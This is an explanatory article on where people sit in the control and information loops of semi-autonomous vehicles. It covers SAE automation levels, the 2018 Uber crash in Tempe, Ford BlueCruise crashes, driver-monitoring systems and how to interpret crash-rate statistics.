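# Where people sit in the information flow of semi-autonomous vehicles: conventional, hybrid and human-centric designs

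## The control loop, the system boundary and the three kinds of design

A semi-autonomous vehicle operates on its own under some conditions and needs a person to complete its task in others. Examples include cars that hold their lane while the driver watches, robotaxis whose software can request help from staff in a distant office, and airliners that fly on autopilot. Their designers must determine what information the vehicle can gather and which decisions it can make on its own, what information must still come from people, and what resources are needed to get it.

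Designs for semi-autonomous vehicles fall into roughly three families. In a conventional design, the automation drives and a person supervises it or stands by. In a hybrid design, the person and the automation drive at the same time, for instance by turning the same steering wheel. In a human-centric design, engineers start with the person and design the machine around them. The closed loop and the system boundary, two ideas from engineering, help to tell these families apart.

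### A loop that steers a car, and what it lacks

Take a car that keeps itself in the middle of its lane. A camera measures how far the car has strayed from the centre. A computer works out a steering correction, a motor turns the wheels, the car moves, and the camera measures again, many times a second. This is a closed loop: a controller senses the result of its own action and corrects the next one. In its barest form the rule inside the computer is a single line,

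steering angle = −k × e,

where e is the distance from the lane centre and k is a fixed number that sets how hard the car corrects. At 30 centimetres too far right the car steers left, and at 10 centimetres it steers left a third as hard. (A working controller also uses the direction in which the car is pointing, because this rule alone would make the car weave.) The attraction of the arrangement is that the controller needs no knowledge of what pushed the car off course. A gust of wind and a sloping road both show up as a change in e. An open-loop controller sends out its commands without checking what came of them, so the same gust would carry the car out of its lane.

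The control loop works only because somebody has already decided which lane and road the car should be on and where it should go. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the "levels" of driving automation, defines the dynamic driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there and planning manoeuvres. The task excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, and even a car at the highest SAE level gets its destination from a person. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the same definition of the task and describes it as the current consensus. The division between driving and travel decisions follows time scales that BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)*, an entry in a British vocabulary, takes from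 a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon: milliseconds for keeping within a lane, seconds for overtaking and longer for choosing a destination.

Besides a goal, the loop may lack information about what its sensor readings mean. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote employee sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The cameras had recorded the bag adequately, but the loop lacked the information that it did not matter. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) attributes a similar weakness in optimisation software to its design, because the software can account only for variables that its designers thought important and could quantify. Route-planning software without information about an accident will send the car into the queue behind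 it.

A police officer can also give permission to break a rule, for example by announcing over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign. SAE International uses this case to distinguish people who merely create conditions that the automation senses from people who drive a vehicle remotely. Even if the car's software reads the sign correctly, the authority to disregard it comes from someone who has no part in running the vehicle.

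Better perception software will leave fewer objects, such as bags, that are hard to identify. People will still need to set destinations, and better software will do little to reduce the need for their permission to waive a traffic rule, since the right to waive it does not depend on camera performance. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, concluded more generally that systems under human supervision "can never be completely closed", because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals.

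### What it costs to bring a person in

Interaction cost is the working time, attention, delay, money and risk of error involved in getting information from a person into the machine or back. The delay holds up the vehicle and perhaps the traffic behind it, and the money pays the wages of whoever sits in the seat or at the desk.

Attention is perhaps the hardest of these to secure. Cummings reports that people find it very difficult to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and that even an alert person's muscles take about half a second to respond. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 15 metres in that half second, not counting the time the person needs to work out what is going on.

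Other problems build up slowly. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists six. People lose track of the road or of what the automation is doing, they lose skill, and their workload swings between too little and too much. They also change their behaviour because the automation is there, rely on it too heavily (misuse), or leave useful automation switched off (disuse). Losing track of the automation produces what human-factors researchers call a mode error, an action that would be right if the machine were in a different state. For example, a driver might let go of the wheel believing that lane-keeping is on when it has switched itself off.

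The evidence for these drawbacks is uneven. On loss of skill, de Winter and colleagues cite a 1958 laboratory experiment in which participants learned to hold a model plane level and pointed straight ahead against disturbances. When they returned one to two years later, they did worse in the first 15 minutes than at the end of practice. This shows that skills fade without practice, but there is little direct evidence that automation causes the fading, because a proper test would need one group of operators to give up the automation for a long period while another group kept using it. Automation also doesn't always reduce awareness. In some driving studies, people who had a reason to stay attentive noticed more with the automation on, probably because it had freed them from manual work.

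Mistrust also causes problems. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that an operator who doubts the automation will spend much more time checking its low-level functions and, beyond some point, will prefer to do the job by hand. This behaviour depends on how trustworthy the machine seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Providing more information does not solve the problem, because reading it also takes attention. Sheridan and Hennessy's ideal system would give the supervisor everything a particular decision needs "but no more". Some planning software goes further and quantifies the burden of a question to decide whether asking is worthwhile.

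### Where to draw the boundary

Whether a cost shows up in a design at all depends on what the designer counts as part of the system. The system boundary is the line between the system and its environment, and people are the awkward case. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, took up the problem in 2009 as safety engineers concerned mainly with unmanned aircraft. In theory, they write, an analyst could put people outside the system altogether and label them "the operator" or "the environment". In practice autonomous machines need people for all sorts of reasons. They describe seven roles:

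- The person is a safety function, standing by to intervene when something goes wrong. The designer then has to show that the intervention will come reliably, and discussions of autonomy often skip that step.
- The person does what the machine cannot. This makes the person part of the machine's mechanism, and the analyst has to treat them that way.
- The person supplies general intelligence. Even following a written procedure takes interpretation and judgement, which the computers of 2009 could not provide.
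- The person is a go-between, who passes messages between the machine and other people and explains to them what state the machine is in.
- The person maintains the machine. Maintenance errors have brought down unmanned aircraft.
- The person is a peer, such as another road user, who has to be able to predict what the machine will do. Driving on either side of an empty road is safe, but Britain's Highway Code tells everyone to keep left so that traffic can flow both ways. For the same reason a machine can be "too clever and flexible to be safe".
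- The person rescues the machine when it gets stuck. A British Army officer died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone.

A designer who thinks only of "the driver" will find the first few roles and miss the rest. One person may also hold several roles at once, and Alexander and colleagues insist that people under pressure will act outside the roles the designer gave them.

The paper's main concern is the safety function, because of what the nuclear and chemical industries call the control-room problem. Plant operators struggle to stay vigilant through long quiet periods, then must suddenly act without the understanding or practice they need. According to the paper, pilots and air-traffic controllers have largely avoided this problem because their work keeps them busy. A supervisor of a highly autonomous vehicle would have a job more like the plant operator's.

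Alexander and colleagues offer two ways to draw the system boundary, one adequate and one good. The adequate one, the "Combined Autonomous System", contains the machine, its control interface and one responsible operator, and the analyst examines this unit in each expected scenario. From outside, the unit looks the same as a vehicle with a crew. It has to stop at a red light whether the software or the person applies the brake, so the top-level safety requirements need not mention autonomy. The arrangement also suits laws and institutions that assume a particular person is in charge. Its weakness, which Alexander and colleagues acknowledge, is that it leads towards "one operator, one site of blame". If the operator is by definition the responsible part, an investigator can stop at the operator and never examine the design that gave them an impossible job.

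The good answer is a whole-system model of the kind that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson promotes, which treats people and machines alike as components with responsibilities, capabilities and constraints. It divides the large question of "the human role" into many smaller ones, such as who needs to know that a sensor has failed, and how soon. However, few engineers know how to build such a model. Alexander and colleagues could not point to a textbook for beginners, and Leveson's own book was still unfinished when they wrote. The work requires knowledge of several engineering fields, and the usual tools, such as fault trees, are poorly suited to the dynamics of complex systems.

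The paper argues from engineering experience and tests neither option, but its distinction is useful for road vehicles. A private car with one driver fits the Combined Autonomous System well, but a robotaxi fleet fits it poorly. The people involved in a fleet include dispatchers, remote assistants, passengers and mechanics, and none of them is the single responsible operator the definition requires.

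System boundaries can also move. Frizell and Weir (2024) point out in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that every system sits inside a larger one, so what counts as a "complete task" is partly a matter of opinion and may shift later. They write about highly automated warships, but their warning that often "the operator is excluded from the process, but not from the larger task" also applies to cars. A motorway pilot may handle the motorway completely, but the driver still has a part in the journey after the exit.

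A design can also place a person at the system boundary who is not actually performing that role. SAE International assigns roles according to what the design expects of people, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it".

### Being in control and being informed

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for a person directing a machine that runs its own loop. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense, the person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its sensors and motors. Their broader sense also covers a computer that turns a person's commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because in either case the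 supervisor sees and acts only through the computer.

The supervisor's work has five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. These steps form loops that run at very different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments quickly while monitoring, takes longer to go from intervening to giving new instructions, and applies lessons to the next plan only after a long delay. The simplest case in the workshop report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. In a more complex case, one supervisor may direct many machines at once, which makes supervision cheap but prevents the supervisor from being aware of everything that happens.

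Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "in the loop", which has spread far beyond engineering, now blurs the difference between two kinds of loop. In a control loop, information flows from the sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors and brakes, so something happens by default. In an information loop, a person is kept informed, as when someone asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop", but does nothing by default. A driver who supervises by watching the road while the car steers is in the information loop, but is outside the control loop until they touch a control.

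Wilson and colleagues mainly target software that makes or recommends decisions, for instance in health care. The outcome there does not normally flow back to the source of the information, so they see no loop. Vehicles do have a loop, and the paper reproduces one of Sheridan's drawings as an example of a genuine human in the loop. Their demand to say what the person can see, when they can act, and whether their action changes anything still applies to cars. They also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Those studies concern decision systems in general and prove nothing about steering, but they do count against the assumption that adding a person must make a system safer.

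The two loops are also less separate in a car than the distinction implies, because taking someone out of the control loop can, over time, take them out of the information loop as well. De Winter and colleagues describe how a person who hands over direct control tends to check the road and the automation's displays less.

### Levels and stages

Two classifications are widely used to describe what the person does and what the automation does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In a car, for example, radar detects an object, software classifies it as a pedestrian, the software selects braking, and the brakes engage. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A night-vision display helps the driver acquire information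 but leaves the driver to analyse it, decide and act.

The SAE levels describe how a feature divides the driving task between person and machine. The table matches them to the four stages only roughly, because SAE International counts carrying out a response as part of monitoring the road, and because features at Levels 1 and 2 also monitor the road to a limited extent.

| SAE level | Acting: steering and speed | Acquiring, analysing, deciding: watching the road and responding | Who takes over after a failure or at the feature's limits | Conditions of use |
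|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

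The levels apply to individual features, so the same car may offer a Level 2 feature on one road and a Level 3 feature on another. It runs at Level 0 when the driver switches both off.

Level 3 causes the most confusion. Frizell and Weir describe it as automation that the driver has to monitor, and therefore call it nearly unusable for extended driving. SAE International requires only that the person be receptive to an alert, as someone can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. Experiments, rather than the definition, have to establish whether people can take over a moving car on those terms.

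Neither classification specifies much about who prevails when the person and the computer disagree. An older ten-level scale, which Cummings reprints, is more specific. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the person is distracted and does nothing, the computer therefore acts at level 6 but not at level 5. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

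Researchers dispute how well such scales predict behaviour. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. This doubt is a reason to use the levels and stages as a vocabulary and to look elsewhere for evidence about safety.

### Lists of what people and machines do better

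Designers had lists before they had levels of automation. In 1951, a US National Research Council committee preparing for a national air traffic control system wrote down what people and machines each do better, in what is now known as the Fitts list. In the version that Frizell and Weir reprint, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once.

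Frizell and Weir call the list "remarkably relevant today", but some entries seem outdated. People no longer have an advantage in storing information long term, and their advantage in perceiving patterns is no longer reliable. The list is more accurate about human weaknesses. People are still poor at repetitive work, and Frizell and Weir add that people are just as poorly suited to monitoring a machine that does it.

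A deeper objection would apply even if every entry were correct. Cummings reports the criticism that such lists identify places where an engineer can replace a person with a machine. But automation, in the words of Parasuraman and colleagues, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". If a machine takes over the steering because it steers more consistently, the driver gets the new job of watching it steer, whether or not people are good at that.

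Cummings prefers to divide work between people and automation by how uncertain the task is. Keeping an aircraft on its heading is a practised skill with clear feedback, and automation does it better than people. Automation is also suited to following rules if the sensors are reliable enough for it to pick the right one. As uncertainty grows, she gives more of the work to human knowledge and experience. Her 2014 examples of what computer vision could not do are now dated, but the principle holds up better. One practical problem is that people must handle the hard cases without the practice they would have got from the easy ones.

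### Three kinds of design

In a conventional design, the automation closes the control loop by itself. The person is outside the loop, as a supervisor or fallback, and exchanges information with the automation through displays, alerts and controls. Supervised cars, cars that hand control back to the driver, and robotaxis with remote assistants all work this way. When control passes between the person and the machine, it passes completely. Human-factors researchers call this traded control, meaning that the two work on the same task at different times.

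In a hybrid design, the driver and the automation feed the same loop at the same time, and a rule combines their inputs. When they act together on one control, such as a steering wheel that the driver and a motor both turn, this is called shared control. De Winter and colleagues object that even specialists use "shared control" for any imperfect automation in which a person matters, although much of it is traded control. They also exclude warnings from shared control, because a driver who hears a warning still has to decide and act alone.

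In a human-centric design, engineers arrange the machine around the person. The machine senses the person's state and is meant to serve their goals and authority. Aviation has long used this approach, under the name human-centred automation. By contrast, Cummings finds that many control engineers see the person as "a mere disturbance in the system" that good design should remove. Sensing the driver is not enough to make a design human-centric. Many conventional cars use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road, but they do so to keep the driver supervising the automation. In a human-centric car, the automation should help the driver.

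These labels are not standardised. SAE International uses "conventional vehicle" for any vehicle that needs a driver on board for at least part of every trip, which includes some cars with Level 4 features but excludes robotaxis. "Hybrid" is more confusing, because researchers on cyber-physical systems (machines in which software and physical equipment work closely together) use it to describe the kind of information that comes from the person. In *Distributed intelligence in industrial and automotive cyber–physical systems*, Piperigkos, Gkillas and colleagues (2024) distinguish systems that people control directly, systems that passively monitor people's actions and bodily signals, and "hybrid combinations of both". Vempaty, Kailkhura and Varshney (2018) make the same division in *Human-Machine Inference Networks for Smart Decision Making*, without using the word "hybrid". A car that takes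 voice commands and also watches for drowsiness is hybrid in this sense, but it is still conventional in the sense used here if the automation does all the steering. In *Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Munir, Stankovic and colleagues (2013) listed as one of the field's three main challenges that the types of human-in-the-loop control were not fully understood, and the vocabulary has not settled since.

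One car can also mix designs. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who shares the steering with a motor while adaptive cruise control holds the distance to the car ahead. The steering is hybrid and the speed control is conventional. It therefore makes sense to classify each function rather than the whole vehicle, and to ask where the system boundary lies, what crosses it, what drawbacks the crossing has and who has final authority.

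In the example of the empty bag in the road, the system boundary encloses the car and its software but not the remote employee. The car sends out camera pictures and receives an instruction to proceed. The drawbacks are that the car has to stop, the employee has to spend time on it, and the bag may not be empty. Under SAE International's definitions, a remote driver has the authority to overrule the automation's steering and speed. A remote assistant only informs or advises, and the automation continues to do all of the driving.

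## The driver as monitor: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and supervised cars on sale today

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own driving software, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. This is the simplest form of the conventional design, in which the person monitors the car.

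The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame, obtained the car's sensor logs and a video of the operator. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses them to reconstruct what the software detected and where the operator was looking, to within fractions of a second.

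### The last six seconds

Radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and prediction | What the car did | Operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Drove on | Down, towards the centre console |
| 5.2 | "Other" (unknown object), standing still | Drove on | Down |
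| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Drove on | Down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Drove on | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and "other" | Drove on | Down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Drove on | Down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Drove on | Down |
| 1.5 | "Other", standing still, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around the object | Down |
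| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking, with no alert | Down, then up to the road at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | On the road |
| 0.02 | None recorded | Automation switched off as the operator turned the wheel | On the road |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly in the last seconds because its planned route turned right just ahead. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

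The sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software did not predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the goal assigned to its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Each time an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The pedestrian's class changed so often that the software had almost no earlier positions to use. As she walked straight across the car's path, it alternately predicted that she would stay still in the next lane or travel along it.

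Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber's software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could have inferred a crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had programmed a one-second pause called "action suppression". During the pause the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. After the pause the software could brake hard, at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if that would avoid the collision altogether, not if it would merely make it less severe.

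Besides the pause, Uber limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared per second. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and moving at about 19 metres per second. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that braking at once, within the build-up limit, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and quadrupled the build-up limit. With the new limit, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

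### A safety plan that depended on the operator

Uber relied on its operators to handle hazards that the software could not. It required them to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. According to the NTSB, the operator was the primary countermeasure in an emergency and had to recognise the hazard herself.

The car gave her very little help with this. A tablet on the centre console displayed the route and the car's movement, and let her log unusual events. She received no alert while the classification kept changing or when the pause began. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car never showed her that its software was tracking something near the road and could not classify it consistently, which is information an attentive supervisor could have used.

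Even with an earlier alert, the operator would have needed to be watching the road already. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that the automation was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. At that speed of response, an alert at the start of the pause would have come too late. An alert 3.8 seconds before impact, when the classification began to change repeatedly, would have left her less than a second to brake. A car that sounded an alert at every uncertain classification would also do so very often, and operators would probably learn to ignore it.

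Records from a streaming service show that the operator's phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to avoid hitting her. It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

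Uber had also disabled other protections that might have made up for an inattentive operator. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

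Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator so that it could run more cars. The operator in the Tempe crash therefore had more to do and nobody beside her to notice that she was watching television. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

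When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing the radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority.

### Why people are bad at monitoring

The timing supports, up to a point, the view that one employee's phone use explains the Tempe crash. The programme on her phone started at 9:16 p.m., around the time the car set off, so her attention did not wear down after a long, dull watch. She had decided beforehand that the car did not need her full attention.

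But she had reasons to think so. She had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber's camera checks were infrequent, but they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less carefully when it seldom fails.

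The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, she argued, and then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including monitoring the automation. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the person cannot check them in real time. The operator also faces the control-room problem of having to take over in the hardest situations without recent practice. Improving the automation makes this worse, because failures become rarer and more surprising.

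Two laboratory experiments measured parts of the problem. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied why radar operators missed submarines. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped a double step, which happened only now and then. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

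Mackworth's volunteers had no automation to rely on. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested people who did, in a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites. Their volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers also had to catch the faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing between high and low. In a follow-up, the volunteers only had to monitor, and they did it well under both conditions.

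The follow-up found that people can monitor automation, at least in short laboratory sessions, if nothing else competes for their attention and failures come often enough to keep them suspicious. This complicates the usual conclusion that they cannot. Both conditions are hard to meet in a car with a good driving system. The volunteers saw faults within minutes, whereas a car's owner may drive for months without one. Drivers with nothing to do also get bored and will usually find something else to occupy them.

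Researchers call the combined result the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who stops steering and braking gradually loses track of what the car is doing and what is around it, and must rebuild that understanding before they can act sensibly. How long this takes is the central question for cars that formally hand control back to the driver. The Tempe operator looked up about a second before the crash and needed nearly all of that second to begin turning the wheel.

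### The same arrangement in private cars

Uber gave its operators three weeks of training and a job description, whereas owners of supervised cars have a manual. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, so the driver still has to watch the road. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on certain motorway-type roads that Ford has mapped in detail.

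In 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in this hands-free mode drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February and the other in Philadelphia on 3 March. The crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a design that closely resembles the one in Tempe. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control deliberately does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design for the same reason as Uber. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind.

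The Mach-E also has automatic emergency braking, which operates separately from the cruise control. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to respond at high speed and at night. The driver therefore had to avoid stopped vehicles on a fast road. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph cut-off. An owner who has felt the car brake smoothly behind slower traffic hundreds of times could reasonably expect it to do the same behind a stopped car.

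In both cases the driver directly ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped vehicle, which suggests that a person watching the road could respond in time, but barely. In Philadelphia, the driver who swerved lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford driver in San Antonio was looking at the car's central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. The Ford driver in Philadelphia had been drinking, was probably using her phone and was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. BlueCruise allowed drivers to use it at that speed and in roadworks.

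Stopped vehicles are a recurring hazard for systems of this kind. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, over five crashes that killed three people. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes were into stopped vehicles and that they injured another 11 people.

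### Checking that the driver is watching

Manufacturers accept that drivers' attention drifts, so they build in checks. The older method measures small turning forces on the steering wheel as evidence that the driver is holding it. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without such a force. The newer method uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Both methods measure behavior that usually accompanies attention, but an inattentive driver can still hold the wheel or look at the road.

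The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, observed drivers for a month in cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they were much more likely to check their phones or eat with the system on than when driving unassisted. Some did so while meeting every attention requirement, because they had learned that an occasional nudge on the wheel prevented warnings. Tesla owners report similar behaviour. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera's *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises a study by Nordhoff and colleagues of 103 interviews, in which users described the hands-on-wheel check as easy to get around or misunderstand.

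A camera should be harder to satisfy, but much depends on the rule it applies. Ford's system started a timer when the driver looked away from the road and gave a warning at five seconds. Any glance at the road lasting 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96 percent of the time looking elsewhere without ever getting a warning.

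The San Antonio driver came fairly close to this pattern. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Earlier it had twice detected him looking away, and it sounded warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds. Each warning briefly brought his eyes back to the road, which met the timer's requirement but did little to help him understand the traffic.

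In Philadelphia the camera failed in a different way. It recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a still image shows her holding a rectangular object, probably her phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, and Ford had not designed it to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

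Some of these faults look fixable. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already requires cars to detect repeated short glances away from the road to earn its top safety rating. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system detect such glances too, and that its cameras recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. Changing the driver's task may also help. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that drivers whose cars let them steer alongside the automation were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel. Even a perfect eye tracker could not establish whether a driver looking at the road was thinking about something else.

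European and many other countries regulate these systems under UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024. It covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed continuously while the driver stays responsible. To be sold under the regulation, a car must monitor whether the driver is still engaged, step up its warnings if not, and bring itself to a stop if the driver does not respond. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what a system can do, and they must report safety problems that arise in use. Later amendments made hands-free driving on motorways possible.

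The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has no equivalent standard. The NTSB asked for one after the Ford crashes, along with national guidelines on how fast a car should go and which other safety features must be on while such a system is in use. In the Mach-E, a driver could switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise.

### Whether supervised cars crash less

Individual crashes cannot show whether supervised automation is dangerous overall, because people crash too. Manufacturers make this point with large numbers. Ford announced in 2026 that its customers had driven 1 billion hands-free miles in five years (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Tesla reported about one crash for every 6.4 million miles driven with Autopilot, its older and simpler system, in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a US average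 of about one for every 700,000 miles.

The two figures behind Tesla's apparent ninefold advantage measure different things. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another active restraint, while the national figure comes from police reports and includes many milder crashes. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, with or without Autopilot.

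An invented example shows how much the type of road can matter. Suppose that people crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles in towns, and drive equally far on each. Their overall rate is one crash every 800,000 miles. An automated system that does not affect safety, but that drivers use only on motorways, would still have one crash every 2 million miles and look two and a half times as safe. Newer cars and more careful owners would widen the gap.

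Ford's billion miles measures use, so judging safety from it also requires a count of crashes. Average driving in the United States produces about 12 deaths per billion miles, and fewer on motorways. The three deaths in San Antonio and Philadelphia are well below that, but nobody knows whether they are the only ones. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post the driver had written on an owners' forum. Its cars did not send the company data on whether an airbag had gone off. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of such crashes is probably incomplete.

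Comparisons that make supervised cars look bad can have the same weakness. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an analysis by the car-search company iSeeCars in which Tesla had the highest fatal crash rate of any brand, at 5.6 per billion miles. That rate covers all driving in Tesla models from 2018 to 2022, with the automation on or off, so it doesn't measure what the automation contributed.

A better test compares versions of the same car. Studies of this kind on the Nissan Rogue, a family SUV, at first seemed to favour automation. Edmunds' *iihs finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports IIHS results showing that Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without them. The reduction was 54 percent with adaptive cruise control added and, according to Automotive Fleet, 62 percent with ProPILOT Assist, which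 also keeps the car centred in its lane.

The researcher, Jessica Cicchino, then found that the extra benefit was just as large on slow roads as on fast ones. If ProPILOT was preventing crashes, the benefit should have been larger on fast roads, because drivers are most likely to use it there and because below 37 mph its lane-centring works only when there is another car to follow. The likely cause was therefore something else about the cars or their owners, such as better headlights. Similarly, for BMW and Mini cars, adding lane-centring to adaptive cruise control made almost no difference to insurance claims for damage to other people's property.

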